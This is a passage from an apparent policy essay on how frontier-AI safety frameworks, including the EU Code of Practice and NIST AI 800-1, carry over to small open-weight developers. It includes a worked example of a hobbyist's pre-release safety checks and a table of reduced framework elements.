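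These terms reduce the committees and paperwork but not the tests. That seems right for models that pose systemic risk, the only ones the chapter covers, because a small firm's model could do as much damage as a large firm's. The more valuable concession, open to firms of any size, exempts a model that counts as similarly safe or safer from outside evaluation, a public summary of its report and routine six-monthly updates. A company can also proceed without an outside evaluator if it searches properly, finds no qualified one and allows for the extra uncertainty.

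A university lab would probably not qualify for the small-firm terms. EU law generally counts a firm as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 staff, and a team like the one behind Apertus belongs to institutions with thousands. The size test would apply to the whole university rather than the lab, as would revenue thresholds in America.

NIST's AI 800-1 addresses developer size in a single sentence, which allows practices to vary with a developer's "size and resources". The document doesn't list what a small developer may leave out, but several of its general practices suit a small team. It recommends that developers start with inexpensive automated tests and use more precise ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying. If they can't put as much effort into testing as an attacker could, they should account for the difference when they interpret the results. They need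 a detailed profile of possible attackers mainly when a model might add to the dangerous capabilities already available.

AI 800-1 also lightens the work for people who adapt someone else's model. They can start with the original developer's information and concentrate on safeguards and responding to misuse. This works only if the original developer publishes enough information.

The guidelines exclude most small models because they define a dual-use foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters. They also exclude specialised models, although they state that people can misuse many of those too. The guidelines therefore don't cover an 8-billion-parameter chatbot or a small virus model, though they would be useful to the developers of both. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed the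 draft as under consideration in December 2025, nine months after the consultation closed.

### A volunteer's release, hour by hour

Suppose a volunteer fine-tunes an open 8-billion-parameter model to answer gardening questions in Welsh. He has a gaming computer and 20,000 questions and answers from a forum, which has given him permission to use them. The times below are illustrative estimates for someone who can already fine-tune a model but has never tested one for safety.

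| Check before upload | Time |
|---|---|
| Read the original's model card, licence and any outside test results | 1 hour |
| Write down which findings would stop the release | 15 minutes |
| Search the data for personal details and dangerous topics, and read 200 random examples | 3 hours |
| Give both versions the same 100 harmful requests | 2 hours |
| Give both versions the 868 biology questions | 2 hours |
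| Save the weights in a safe file format and turn on two-factor login | 15 minutes |
| Write the model card, including the results | 2 hours |
| Ask another person to read it and discuss it | 30 minutes |
| **Total** | **11 hours** |

That is more than a week's work for most unpaid maintainers. A second release would be quicker because the software would already be working.

Reading 200 examples at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes. If he finds nothing wrong in them, up to 1.5% of the data, or 300 examples, could still contain a problem. The automatic search is meant to find these problems, but it may miss Welsh names and addresses. He should also translate some of the harmful requests, since a model that refuses them in English may answer them in Welsh.

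Three findings should stop the developer. The first is material in the data that he can't remove and can't lawfully or safely publish. Data from a gardening forum, for example, is unlikely to include notes on nerve agents but may well include members' home addresses.

He should also stop if his model refuses far fewer harmful requests than the original. With 100 requests, a fall from 90 refusals to 85 could easily be due to chance, but a fall to 70 almost certainly isn't. He might set his limit at a fall of 15 and then read the answers that changed, because the original may have refused harmless questions, such as how to kill slugs. If the new answers are harmful, he can add examples of refusals to his data and train again. This would normally delay the release by a weekend.

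The most serious finding would be a clear rise in the model's score on the biology questions. Training a model for gardening shouldn't improve its virology, and with 868 questions a rise of five percentage points would be hard to explain by luck. If he sees such a rise, he should keep the weights private until somebody who knows biology has looked at both the data and the answers. If he can't find anyone, he shouldn't publish. A university biosafety committee or AISI might help with this step, which he can't do alone, but neither has a duty to advise hobbyists.

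If all the checks go well, he can say that his version seems no more dangerous than the original. The model card should make clear that this doesn't show the version is safe.

After release, he should give users a way to reach him and try in good faith to correct mistakes. He could check the model's discussion page once a week. If someone reports a serious problem, he should add a warning at once, fix the model if he can, and mark the old version as withdrawn. He should tell Hugging Face if the problem could hurt people, and tell the original developer if it came from the original model. He should not be required to track or recall copies.

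Fifteen minutes a week comes to 13 hours a year, more than all the checks before upload, so a duty without an end date would take the most time of any part of the scheme. A year seems reasonable for an ordinary model, after which the developer could mark it as unmaintained and hand it to anyone who wants it. Companies under the Code must keep records for at least five years and report some serious incidents within two days, a deadline that a volunteer on a two-week holiday couldn't meet.

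The table sets out what the nine elements become for a small developer who publishes weights.

| Framework element | How it carries over | Reduced form |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Unchanged in principle | Borrow a threshold, or require no gain over the original on dangerous tasks |
| Weight security | Matters before release, then secrecy loses its purpose | Private files until release, and two-factor login throughout |
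| Deployment safeguards | Server controls lose their purpose | Filtered data, intact refusals and safe defaults |
| Halting deployment | Carries over until release | A written promise not to publish after certain findings |
| Halting development | Loses most of its purpose | Ask an expert before starting on hazardous data |
| Capability elicitation | Needs outside help | Compare with the original, and find a specialist if the result is worrying |
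| Timing of tests | Reduced | Test before each upload and after any major change |
| Accountability | Needs at least one other person | A second reader, published results and a contact address |
| Updating the policy | Almost unchanged | Reread the rules before each new release |
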